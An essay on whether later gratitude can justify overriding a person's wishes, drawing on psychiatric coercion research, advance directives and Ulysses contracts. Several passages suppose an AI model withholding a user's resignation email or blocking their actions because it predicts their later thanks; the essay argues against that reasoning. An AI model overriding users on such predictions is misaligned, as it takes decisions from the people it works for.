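Parents who make a reluctant child practise the piano often say that the child will be glad one day. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), described such restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of them. He called this future-oriented consent, because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now. Chwang points out in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) that Dworkin made the suggestion only briefly and only about parents. Dworkin also presented it as a limit on the power parents already have, so it doesn't give anyone else that power.

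Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed the idea into a general theory. Carter defined a paternalistic act as coercive interference whose main purpose is the person's own welfare. In her view, whether such an act is justified depends on the person's actual consent, which may come afterwards. The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied similar reasoning to hospitals. According to his "thank you" theory, doctors may treat some patients against their will because the patients will be grateful once they recover.

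In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) considers and rejects the rule that it is morally permissible to do something to you now if I can predict that you will be glad I did it, and that your gladness will be reasonable and well informed. Under this rule, an assistant could hold back the midnight resignation email whenever it could predict that you would sincerely thank it in the morning.

### What patients say after involuntary treatment

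Psychiatry offers the best test of this prediction, because doctors regularly override patients' refusals and researchers can interview the patients later. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to two American hospitals, and interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge. Of the 64 who had said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had agreed with their admission later said they hadn't needed it.

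But some of those 64 patients had entered hospital voluntarily despite their doubts. Of those whom doctors had committed, only 39% changed their minds. Looking back, patients felt as coerced as they had at the time, and their feelings about the admission hadn't improved. Gardner and colleagues concluded that "thank you" was a misleading name for the theory, since people may accept that they needed treatment without being grateful to those who forced it on them. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found a similar gap in South Africa. At discharge, two-thirds of patients recognised that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there.

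The European study is much larger. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), recruited 2,326 involuntary patients and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). If any score above 5 counts as approval, 55% approved after one month and 63% after three. At three months, 24% of patients gave a 10 and 13% gave a 0.

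Approval at three months ranged from 46% to 86% between countries. Differences in the patients' diagnoses, symptoms and backgrounds didn't explain this variation, so it may reflect the law, the way staff treated people, or national habits in answering such questions. The English site had some of the least favourable results, and results were similar at 20 other English hospitals, where 45% of patients approved at one month and 50% at three.

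Missing patients make all these figures less certain. Priebe and colleagues interviewed only half of the eligible patients, and by three months they had lost 31% of those. Approval among the recruits would have been about 44% if everyone they lost had disapproved, and about 74% if everyone they lost had approved. The missing patients did resemble the others in age, sex and diagnosis.

Some patients also judge their treatment before they have recovered. Psychiatric News' *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later* describes a study of 115 patients who lacked decision-making capacity. About a month later, 94 of them agreed to an interview about their treatment, but only 35 of those had regained capacity. The thank-you theory relies on the judgement of recovered patients, which the other 59 couldn't yet provide.

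How staff carry out an override seems to affect what people think of it. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, an analysis of ten European countries that overlaps with Priebe's study, 58% of patients who had received forced medication later approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the rest. Christina Katsakou and others asked patients why they thought their admission was right or wrong. Those who thought it was wrong believed something less coercive would have worked, and even some who were glad of the help thought a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough.

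Surveys with fixed questions can miss such reasons. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 291 studies that let patients describe coercion in their own words. In 279 of them, at least one patient reported something negative, and in 167, at least one reported something positive. These counts don't show how many patients felt either way, but they make it hard to treat gratitude as the normal response.

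### Glad of the outcome, opposed to the override

In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned Cowart, then 25, over most of his body. The treatment was extremely painful, and he repeatedly asked his doctors to stop and let him die. A psychiatrist found him competent to decide, but the doctors continued treating him for many months. Cowart survived, blind and with little use of his hands. He later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy to be alive, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors should have respected his refusal.

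Cowart could consistently say that he was happy and that the doctors were wrong, because the first was a judgment about his life and the second about their conduct. Howard makes the same distinction with the example of a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think that the father should not have risked it.

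Many participants with eating disorders in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later acknowledged that inpatient or involuntary treatment had been necessary, though their overall view of it was negative. Young people with anorexia may be more forgiving. According to *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, many express gratitude for compulsory treatment as they recover, particularly if they have good relationships with their carers and the staff.

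The wording of the question therefore matters. Gardner and colleagues asked patients whether they had needed to be in hospital, which is mostly about the outcome. Priebe and colleagues asked whether it was right that they were admitted, which is closer to asking about the decision to override them. If an assistant holds back the resignation email, the user might be relieved in the morning to still have a job but revoke the assistant's access to their email. Researchers who asked only "Are you glad it wasn't sent?" would count this user as a success.

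### Growing attached to the life one gets

The person may later approve of the override itself, but even sincere, reasonable approval can be a poor guide to what someone should have done, as Harman (2009) explains in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. In one of Harman's examples, a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her later attitude will be reasonable, because parents needn't wish their children out of existence just because life would have been easier without them. But she has no child to love yet, so she can't use that attitude as a reason to conceive now.

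If she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. The same reasoning would therefore support both having a baby now and waiting.

Choosing whichever option would make a person more glad doesn't solve the problem, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence, even when prudence is right. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be passionately glad of the child if she had it, and only mildly satisfied at having been sensible if she didn't.

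Harman accepts this kind of reasoning in some cases. Someone choosing between finishing a paper and going to the cinema may correctly think, "If I work, I'll be glad I did." The progress on the paper makes working the better choice, and it is also what they will be glad about. The prediction is misleading when the gladness would come from bad evidence, from love for someone who exists because of the choice, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

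Howard extends the problem to choices made for other people, using a supposedly true story about a circus clown. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and as an old man he blessed his father for it. But the injury had closed off most other lives, so his approval might have been a way of making the best of the one that remained. His father couldn't have relied on that approval to justify the injury, even if he had predicted it perfectly.

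Similar attachments could form if an assistant somehow kept the charity worker in their well-paid job. Over five years, the worker might buy a house, make friends at the office and meet a partner there. They could then be sincerely glad they never resigned, for reasons that didn't exist when they wanted to leave.

### The four combinations

A prediction of later approval covers only the case where the assistant acts. The comparison also requires predicting what the person will think if the assistant holds back. The person might approve or disapprove in each case, which gives four combinations.

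| | If it holds back, they will wish it had acted | If it holds back, they will be glad it did so |
|---|---|---|
| If it acts, they will approve | Supports acting | Glad either way, so no guidance |
| If it acts, they will object | Unhappy either way, so no guidance | Supports holding back |

Only the top-left combination supports overriding the person's current wish. Howard proposes roughly this test but also requires both attitudes to be reasonable. The fourteen-year-old's case is in the top right. For the bottom left, Howard gives the example of Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out, so his parents can't use his later attitudes to decide whether to send him.

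A patient who was admitted to hospital against their wishes can say whether they now think it was right, but can only guess how they would feel if they had stayed at home. Studies of involuntary admission therefore show how many patients later approve of having been admitted, but not how many of those patients would also have approved of staying at home.

Suppose that 63 of every 100 patients would approve if admitted, as in the European study, and that 70 would be glad if left at home. Because 63 + 70 = 133, at least 33 patients must be glad either way. That leaves at most 30 who would be glad only if admitted, and whose attitudes therefore support admission. Patients who would be glad only if left at home always outnumber them by 7. But if only 30 patients in total would be glad to be left at home, those glad only if admitted outnumber those glad only at home by 33. A 63% approval rate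 is compatible with both results.

Across a group, then, the question is whether more people would approve of being overridden than of being left alone. Researchers could estimate this by randomly assigning people to one or the other, but Priebe and colleagues note that ethical and practical reasons may prevent such trials of involuntary admission. A trial with emails would be easier. Users could volunteer to let an assistant delay a random half of their angry late-night messages, then say the next day whether it had done the right thing. This would show which policy people preferred on average, but not whether a particular user would have approved of both, only one or neither.

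Without such a trial, an assistant's own experience could mislead it. If it holds back every angry email and most users thank it, it never learns which users would have been glad they sent theirs.

The forecast about the charity worker has the opposite gap. It covers how they will feel if nobody interferes, which is that they will wish they had stayed, but not how they would feel if the assistant had stopped them. They could regret leaving without wishing that someone had made them stay. If the assistant had stopped them, they might spend those five years resenting it and wondering what charity work would have been like.

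Even the top-left combination isn't conclusive. Harman leaves open whether some experiences could make people reasonably regret a choice that was right, just as love can make them reasonably glad of one that was wrong. Howard's test also assumes that the person acting has the authority to decide, which is why most of the examples concern parents and young children.

### The defenders' reply

Chwang thinks critics have attacked the wrong idea, because consenting to something afterwards is different from being grateful for it. Someone who consents gives up any claim to complain or be compensated. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad the bag is gone and still demand that the prankster pay for it. On this account, Cowart's happiness doesn't count as consent, so his case is no longer a counterexample.

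Chwang also argues that the usual objections to relying on later consent apply equally to consent given beforehand. A person may die before giving the expected consent, but a surgeon can also be deceived into thinking that a patient has agreed to an operation. In both cases, people can act only on what they reasonably believe. People change their minds before an event as well as after it, and brainwashing can produce either kind of consent.

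This shows that later consent can matter, but not that it outweighs a clear refusal now. Chwang accepts that a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given at another time, most obviously with sex. His main example of justified interference comes from Mill, who thought that a passer-by could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them. But that person doesn't know about the danger and hasn't refused to be saved. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* justifies stopping them on the basis of their ignorance rather than any later approval.

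The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, gives a more modest reply that seems better. He argued that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but may show that others were right not to give that refusal too much weight. On this view, approval is evidence about the person's state of mind when they refused. If a patient says after recovering that they were too ill to see they needed help, this is a reason to doubt similar refusals from people who are similarly ill.

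Later approval is most useful as evidence when little else has changed. By eight in the morning, the angry employee has the same job, manager and ambitions as at midnight, and the main difference is that they have calmed down. If they now approve of the delay, their anger probably distorted their judgement, since they can't have grown attached to a new life overnight. The charity worker's approval after five years would be much harder to interpret, because their work, friends and values might all have changed.

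This reply still requires evidence that the person's judgement was impaired when they refused, and predicting that they will be thankful later doesn't provide it. If their approval is so predictable, the assistant can instead ask for permission in advance, while they are calm.

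## How do psychiatric advance directives work, and do they help?

In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient records while well what they would want in a crisis, so that other people don't have to guess. Trials suggest that such documents reduce compulsory hospital admissions by about a quarter on average. But the two largest trials had conflicting results, and some patients reported that staff ignored what they had written.

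### From writing to use

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has twice become manic, refused treatment and ended up in hospital. Between episodes, she knows which medicine helped, which one gave her tremors, and which of her friends can calm her down. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* (Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people with this illness are well placed to plan ahead, because their episodes tend to repeat and they regain decision-making capacity relatively quickly.

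She should write the document when she is stable enough to think about her past illness, according to *Advance Choice Documents* (Gergel, 2025), a guide for the charity Bipolar UK. She can do it alone, with family or friends, or with a clinician. A French trial offered people the help of a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness and training in supporting others (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*). The peer worker met them as often as they needed and could help them discuss the document with their psychiatrist.

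The French form covered early signs of relapse, ways of coping, and preferences for treatment and support. People often want to include more. Stephenson and colleagues review a survey of over 900 people with bipolar disorder, in which 89% wanted to say who should make decisions for them, 77% to cover their finances, 69% to request particular medicines and 68% to refuse some. Someone who makes decisions for the patient may still have to guess, as relatives do, but the document gives them more information about what the patient wants.

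The treating team then has to find the directive. Gergel recommends keeping it in the patient's medical notes and telling family and friends where it is. In the French trial, staff learned of a directive during a crisis only if the patient, a companion or a carer who knew about it mentioned it. If the woman arrives alone at an unfamiliar hospital, too ill to explain, the staff may not know she wrote one.

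The directive takes effect when she lacks capacity for the decision in question. To check this, a clinician might explain the proposed medicine and see whether she can decide about it. If she can't decide about lithium but can still decide who visits her, the directive applies only to the lithium. If she has capacity for both decisions, the staff should ask her what she wants now.

This trigger can come too late. Early in a manic episode, she may still have capacity and refuse the medicine she had asked for. Self-binding directives are meant to address this problem. Doctors in England and Wales can also detain and treat some patients who have capacity, so detaining her doesn't by itself bring the directive into effect.

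Finally, someone has to interpret the directive. If a patient refused one antipsychotic because of the tremors it caused, a clinician must work out whether she would also refuse a newer drug that causes them less often. The directive is much more useful here if it gives her reason as well as the drug's name.

### Who helps, and who agrees

The documents differ mainly in who helps to write them and whether the clinicians have agreed to the contents.

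| Document | Who helps | Clinicians' part in writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive written alone | Nobody | None |
| Facilitated directive | A trained helper, such as a researcher, patient advocate or peer worker | They may discuss it, but needn't agree to it |
| Joint crisis plan | A mediator from outside the treating team | They negotiate it with the patient |
| Advance choice document (England and Wales) | Anyone the patient chooses | Optional |

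*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) describes how a joint crisis plan is made. A project worker first explains the procedure to the patient and, if possible, to the care coordinator. At a second meeting, the patient and the professionals discuss what to do in a crisis and look for solutions they can all accept. The patient can bring a friend, carer or advocate to this meeting. The patient alone decides what information goes in the plan and how to word it.

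Staff are more likely to carry out a plan they have agreed to, but patients may be less frank with people who can detain them. In *Advance directives for patients compulsorily admitted to hospital with serious mental illness*, Papageorgiou, King and colleagues (2002) therefore had researchers, rather than the patients' own clinicians, help patients write their directives. They recognised that clinicians might then feel less committed to a document they had no part in writing.

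In a Dutch trial, *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, courts ordered the admission of 10% of patients who could make a crisis plan with a clinician, 16% of those who could make one with a patient advocate, and 26% of those who received only the usual care. The trial was too small to show whether plans work better when made with a clinician or an advocate.

### The new law in England and Wales

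In England, doctors must normally respect a valid advance refusal of treatment once the patient has lost capacity. But if the patient is detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can generally treat the mental disorder despite the refusal. Joint crisis plans and requests for particular treatments are not binding.

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law on 18 December 2025, would give these documents more weight without making them binding. Its section *Help and information for patients* defines an advance choice document as a written statement, made while a person has capacity, of their decisions, wishes or feelings about their admission, detention or treatment, for use if they lack capacity when the matter arises. Gergel's guide, published before the Act, says that voice notes will do, but an untranscribed recording doesn't seem to meet this definition.

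The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) describes a new duty on health bodies to inform patients about these documents. They must make information available, but they only have to help people they consider it appropriate to help, which leaves them a lot of discretion. They must also bear in mind the particular benefits of making a document within 12 months of leaving hospital.

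When a patient lacks capacity, the clinician in charge must consider any relevant statement the patient wrote earlier. A valid advance refusal of medicine is more binding. If the patient is detained, doctors could override the refusal only if they had a "compelling reason" and an independent doctor certified the treatment in writing after consulting a nurse and another professional involved in the patient's care. Separate rules cover urgent treatment.

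Suppose the woman has refused haloperidol but not olanzapine, and both would be suitable. The doctors then have no "compelling reason" to give her haloperidol. But if she has refused every suitable medicine, that is itself a compelling reason under the Act, and they can give her one if the independent doctor certifies it. She is therefore better protected if she refuses specific medicines and leaves the doctors a suitable alternative.

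In mid-June 2026, the official text still marked both of these treatment rules as not in force. *The Mental Health Act 2025*, a summary by the law firm Hempsons, says that some parts of the Act took effect on 18 February 2026 but most have no start date, partly because staff need retraining and a new code of practice. In its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, Camden Council expects no substantial changes before 2027. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, says full implementation may take about ten years and depends on government spending decisions. Patients can already write a document, but for now the 1983 Act governs what doctors may do with it.

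### What the trials found

Most trials have tested whether offering people a plan reduces compulsory admissions. The table compares people randomly assigned to receive that offer with people who received usual care.

| Trial | People | Type of plan | Compulsory admission, offered a plan | Compulsory admission, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2002 | 156 | Booklet written with a researcher | 19% | 21% |
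| Southern England, 2004 | 160 | Joint crisis plan | 13% | 27% |
| England, 2013 | 569 | Joint crisis plan | 18% | 20% |
| France, 2022 | 394 | Directive, with a peer worker if wanted | 27% | 40% |

Papageorgiou and colleagues ran the first of these trials with patients who were about to leave hospital after compulsory treatment. Each patient had a booklet containing seven statements about their preferences for care, and copies went to their keyworker, family doctor and hospital file. The booklet made no detectable difference. A year later, only 8 of the 59 patients the researchers could interview had found it useful.

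Henderson and colleagues had much better results, with 10 compulsory admissions or treatments among 80 people offered a joint crisis plan and 21 among the 80 in the comparison group. However, this was a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were hospital admissions of any kind and days in hospital, and neither fell by a statistically significant amount.

The third trial, CRIMSON, tested the same sort of plan on a larger scale, with 64 community teams. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports no significant reduction in compulsory admissions, but patients who were offered a plan reported slightly better relationships with their clinicians.

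Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Molyneaux and others, which combined the Dutch trial, the three English ones and a Swiss one. Offering a plan reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%, with a plausible range of 7% to 39%. If 20 in 100 patients would otherwise face compulsory admission, that means about 5 fewer. The Swiss trial lost a third of the people in its plan group. Without that trial, the estimated reduction falls to 22% and is no longer statistically significant.

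The later French trial found a larger effect, although total admissions hardly changed, as in the earlier trials. All 79 people admitted to hospital in the usual-care group were admitted compulsorily at least once, compared with 53 of the 70 admitted in the directive group. Some people may have agreed to admission before being forced. This is probably an improvement, but patients who agree may not be choosing freely if staff have told them they will otherwise be detained.

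More recent research hasn't settled the matter. *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) sets out plans for an English trial based on the Swiss approach, which adds regular follow-up over a year. The trial recruited 80 people to test whether a full trial would be practical, too few to show whether the approach works. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* describes a broader analysis of six trials, which found only a weak link between shared decision-making, including crisis plans, and fewer compulsory admissions.

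### Did anyone use the directives?

The French results give some idea of how much of the benefit came from staff following the directives. Of the 196 people in the directive group, 107 completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and staff followed it for 22. At the usual-care group's rate, about 78 people in the directive group would have been compulsorily admitted, 25 more than the 53 who were.

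The 22 directives that staff followed wouldn't account for the whole difference even if each had prevented a compulsory admission, which is unlikely. The researchers may have missed some uses, since they completed final interviews with only 65% of the group. But some of the effect probably came from writing the directive, which can teach people to recognise a relapse sooner, or from the peer worker's support. Some of the difference may also have been due to chance. The people in the directive group were younger and slightly less ill at the start, although the researchers adjusted for this.

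Poor delivery probably explains some of the weaker results. In London, patients' keyworkers changed often, and some patients left hospital before getting one. Staff sometimes saw the booklets as paperwork, and several patients couldn't remember theirs at the end of the year. Patients wrote the booklets just before leaving hospital, when some may have been too unwell to make full use of the chance.

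In the CRIMSON trial, nearly half the plans came out of routine review meetings, because staff hadn't made time for a separate one. Many patients couldn't remember a crisis-planning meeting, and some said that staff didn't follow their plan when they next became ill. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the two trials of joint crisis plans mainly to clinicians' commitment. In the 2004 trial, a senior nurse whom most of the teams already knew led the planning, while the CRIMSON facilitators were less senior and didn't know the teams.

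This explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The 2004 finding rests on a difference of 11 people, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. CRIMSON's margin of error includes a worthwhile benefit. If plans work only when a respected colleague promotes them, a national programme might get results closer to CRIMSON's.

Compulsory admission is also an indirect measure of whether a directive worked. A patient might avoid hospital but receive medicine she had refused in her directive, or be admitted against her will but get the care she had described. If the aim is to respect what people want, it may be more relevant that French staff followed 22 of 29 directives, though the sample is small.

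### Why so few people have one

Across five US cities, only 4% to 13% of 1,011 psychiatric outpatients had completed a directive, but 66% to 77% said they would want one if someone helped them. Help seems to make a large difference. In a US trial, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) gave 469 people either a session with a trained helper or written information. Of those who had the session, 61% completed a directive or appointed someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of those given written information. In France, 55% of people offered a peer worker completed a directive, compared with 7% of those who weren't.

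Clinicians can contribute to the low uptake of advance directives. In the survey of over 900 people with bipolar disorder, 70% wanted to write a document with a psychiatrist, but only 14% had managed to. Stephenson and colleagues also describe a survey of 650 psychiatrists in England and Wales, 46% of whom would not discuss advance refusals of treatment even if the subject came up.

But not everyone wants a plan. Only 36% of the eligible patients joined Henderson and colleagues' trial. Some who declined already had a plan or thought they were unlikely to become ill again, and others expected that nobody would take notice of it. Even in France, nearly half of the people offered help didn't complete a directive. People who say in a survey that they would like one may feel differently when they have to describe the worst weeks of their lives.

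### Should clinicians be free to depart from a directive?

The main argument for letting clinicians depart from a directive is that its writer can't foresee every situation. The woman may now be pregnant, for example, which could make the medicine she requested dangerous. A refusal of all medicine could also leave her severely ill and detained for months, when treatment might have let her go home in weeks. Other patients and staff may also be at risk while she is untreated.

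Some requests are impossible to meet. One woman in England had written that she would agree to go to a women's crisis house or a women's ward. Both were full when she became ill, and she was detained on a mixed ward.

Critics can respond that doctors must respect a clear advance refusal of cancer treatment, but can override an equally clear refusal of treatment for psychosis if the patient is detained. Patients also have less reason to write a directive if staff can ignore it. The fear of unreasonable instructions seems exaggerated, since research suggests that directives usually contain clinically useful information and rarely ask for anything medically inappropriate. This may be partly because patients have help writing them. In London, the researchers discussed impractical requests with staff and amended them before the directive was final.

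The case for following a directive is strongest when the patient has used it to choose between suitable treatments. She knows better than anyone how each one felt, and following her choice usually has few drawbacks. A refusal of all treatment is much harder to accept, and the 2025 Act makes roughly this distinction. But when a patient has refused every suitable medicine, the independent doctor has to certify only that the treatment is appropriate, that the clinician reached the decision properly and that no acceptable alternative exists. Nobody has to show that she was wrong to refuse, so the Act doesn't really answer the objection about unequal treatment.

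The pooled trials also can't show what binding directives would do, because none of the plans they tested was legally enforceable. Making directives binding might lead staff to take them more seriously. Papageorgiou and colleagues worried that it could also lead staff to detain more patients to avoid instructions they found hard to meet. The researchers saw no sign of this, but their booklet stated that professionals didn't have to comply.

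### Lessons for standing instructions

An assistant's standing instructions can fail for some of the same reasons. The gambler who asked in January for help to stop betting named no trigger comparable to a loss of capacity. They could choose one that the assistant can observe, such as any deposit with a betting site or any bet after ten at night. As in a joint crisis plan, the assistant and the gambler could also work through unclear cases while the gambler is calm, including whether the £2 office sweepstake counts as betting.

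The gambler also needs a way to change the instruction. Patients can revise a directive whenever they have capacity, and the months after a hospital stay are a good time to write one because the experience is recent. The gambler could review the January instruction a day or two after it blocks a bet, when they remember what being blocked was like but are no longer trying to bet.

Software could check an instruction before every relevant action, which a new keyworker with a full caseload is unlikely to do. But the software must still have the instruction. Summer Yue's agent apparently lost hers when the software summarised their conversation, much as a booklet can get lost in an old hospital file.

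## When may an earlier wish override a present refusal?

The case for following an earlier wish over a present refusal is strongest when the person asked others to overrule them, said when to do so, and has since lost the capacity to decide. The case is much weaker while they still have capacity, and psychiatrists and philosophers disagree about whether overruling them is then ever justified. Outside medicine, people bind themselves with locked savings accounts, deposits they can lose, and gambling bans. These help some people, but many break the plan and incur the penalty as well.

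### Tied to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Similarly, in a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person who expects to refuse treatment during a future episode of illness tells doctors to give it anyway. Trials of ordinary directives count a reduction in compulsory admissions as a success, but the writer of a self-binding directive is requesting a compulsory admission.

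*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a former electrician, called P, who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. His family can tell when an episode is starting, but at that point P refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so doctors usually judge that they can't yet compel him to have it. By the time they can, he has done much of the damage. When he is well, P asks to be given compulsory treatment as soon as an episode begins, although he hates it. The early signs he lists include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

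People do all of these things when they are well, so the signs alone are a poor reason to detain anyone. Gergel and Owen propose a procedure that uses them differently:

1. While P is well, he writes the directive with a clinician who knows his history. The clinician checks that he has capacity and that nobody is pressing him.
2. P names the signs of an episode and can say how many of them must appear.
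3. When they appear, his team offers him the treatment they agreed on.
4. If he refuses it, clinicians assess his capacity at once, using what he wrote as evidence.
5. If he lacks capacity, they detain and treat him, and a tribunal or court oversees this in the usual way.

P can change or cancel the directive whenever he has capacity, but not when he lacks it.

The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, and its original law didn't require a loss of capacity for detention. Gergel and Owen cite a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment if a woman showed two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, so ordinary behaviour during the December holidays might have been enough to trigger treatment.

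In England, a directive can't require anyone to detain its writer. It is a request for two doctors and a specially approved professional, often a social worker, to consider. All three must still agree that detention is necessary and lawful.

### What people with the illness think

Most people with bipolar disorder who have answered questions about self-binding support it. In 2017, the charity Bipolar UK invited the 20,134 people on its mailing list to take a survey about planning ahead, and 932 people with the diagnosis completed it. The survey asked whether a person's advance care plan should be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of those who replied, 77% thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

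*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons 565 people with the disorder gave. Of the 463 who supported the directives, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, such as forgetting to update the plan after changing their mind. But 40% thought what they wanted when unwell was still valid. One enjoyed being manic and felt it moved their life on in ways that hospital couldn't. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". A few objected because they trusted doctors to judge what they needed at the time and didn't want old instructions to get in the way.

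Being detained doesn't seem to have turned people against the idea. About 36% of the supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of the opponents.

But the survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers. The question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It also didn't mention force, so someone could have said yes while thinking of a plan to stay at home with a friend.

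Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, interviewed 22 people in Germany, including six with bipolar disorder and six relatives, and made the use of force explicit. Both groups tended to see early admission as help, even if it was involuntary, partly because it could spare people the shame of what they might do while manic. They were more critical of early forced medication. Participants also worried that staff might misuse or misread a directive and wanted someone to monitor its use.

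### Problems in practice

Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees' main complaints were practical. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", which left everyone unsure when excitement became the start of mania. Another patient's sister rang to say things were going wrong, but staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right. A third patient had asked in her directive for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward staff didn't hear about it for a week.

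Courts can also take more than four weeks to authorise treatment under a directive, while an episode can develop in days. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts should apply together, and that a judge should hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

The interviewees raised few objections of principle, but they had all chosen to have a directive or worked with people who had one. Very few Dutch patients have written one, and those who decided against it may have had stronger objections.

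The academic disagreement is about principle. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles, only seven of which contained empirical evidence. The most common arguments for and against self-binding were that it promotes autonomy (38 articles) and that it diminishes it (26 articles). Both can be true, since a directive may help P live by his long-term plans and certainly stops him from doing what he wants on the day.

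The review recommends several safeguards. Clinicians should check the person's capacity both when the person writes the directive and when staff use it. The directive should set a maximum length of treatment and allow refusals as well as requests. Anyone writing a directive should know that staff may overrule what they say in a crisis. Someone independent should review each use without delaying it.

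Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, add that people should be able to request only treatment that has worked for them before, and only after earlier relapses. They also adopt law professor Rebecca Dresser's suggestion that the person writing the directive should say when to abandon it. For example, someone might accept being kept on a locked ward but not being held down.

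### Jessica's directive

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. Jessica, a widowed mother in her fifties, was about to start a new job and feared that another manic episode would make her lose it. In August 2021 she completed a document saying that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". It described how she behaves when she can't make decisions, and warned against prescribing olanzapine, because when manic she stops taking it to avoid gaining weight.

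When she began to relapse, she supported the plan. As the mania grew worse, she rejected it and argued that she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was partly true, since the team had paused the drafting because she was depressed. But the plan included a note in her own words saying that her thinking had cleared, and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. Doctors detained her.

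Almost a year later, after she had recovered, Jessica still wanted staff to follow what she wrote when well, which she had once described as "me being my best friend". She kept the self-binding part of the document. But she had found the assessment at her home frightening, and she added a request that police attend only if necessary.

Studies of involuntary patients usually record only what the patients think afterwards. Jessica asked for the treatment beforehand and approved of it afterwards, which is better evidence that she wanted it. But this is a single case, and the researchers chose it partly because it showed the whole process clearly and Jessica was keen to publish it. She had hoped for early admission, but we also can't tell from this case whether doctors would have detained her any later without the directive.

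Jessica's records carried an alert requiring staff to read the document, but of at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis, only two referred to it when planning her treatment. Both belonged to a team that included people from the research project.

### Can it apply while the person still has capacity?

P's directive may take effect too late if it applies only once he has lost capacity, but if it applies earlier, it overrides a refusal he is legally entitled to make.

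Gergel and Owen think anyone with capacity must be free to cancel their directive. They expect the conflict to be uncommon because mania usually removes capacity, and they cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to hospital with mania had impaired capacity. But P's directive is for the days before P is ill enough to be admitted, when impaired capacity may be less common.

Their better argument is that P's own account can help doctors recognise a loss of capacity that they would otherwise miss. Mania tends to affect people's awareness that they are ill more than their ability to reason. P might explain the risks fluently without seeing that they apply to him, and a doctor who had never met him might not notice. But the argument risks being circular. If doctors treat talking about philosophy and refusing treatment as enough to show that P lacks capacity, the directive will override refusals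 he was capable of making.

Standing and Lawlor would openly allow an earlier wish to override a present refusal in some cases. They point out that Ulysses could probably have passed a capacity test while the Sirens sang. He could have said that he knew everyone before him had died and that he thought the chance of success was worth the risk. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so a person may be above the legal threshold but well below his usual level, and that an earlier directive is a reason to set the threshold higher. The restriction would be temporary, and once the person was stable, he could cancel the directive for good.

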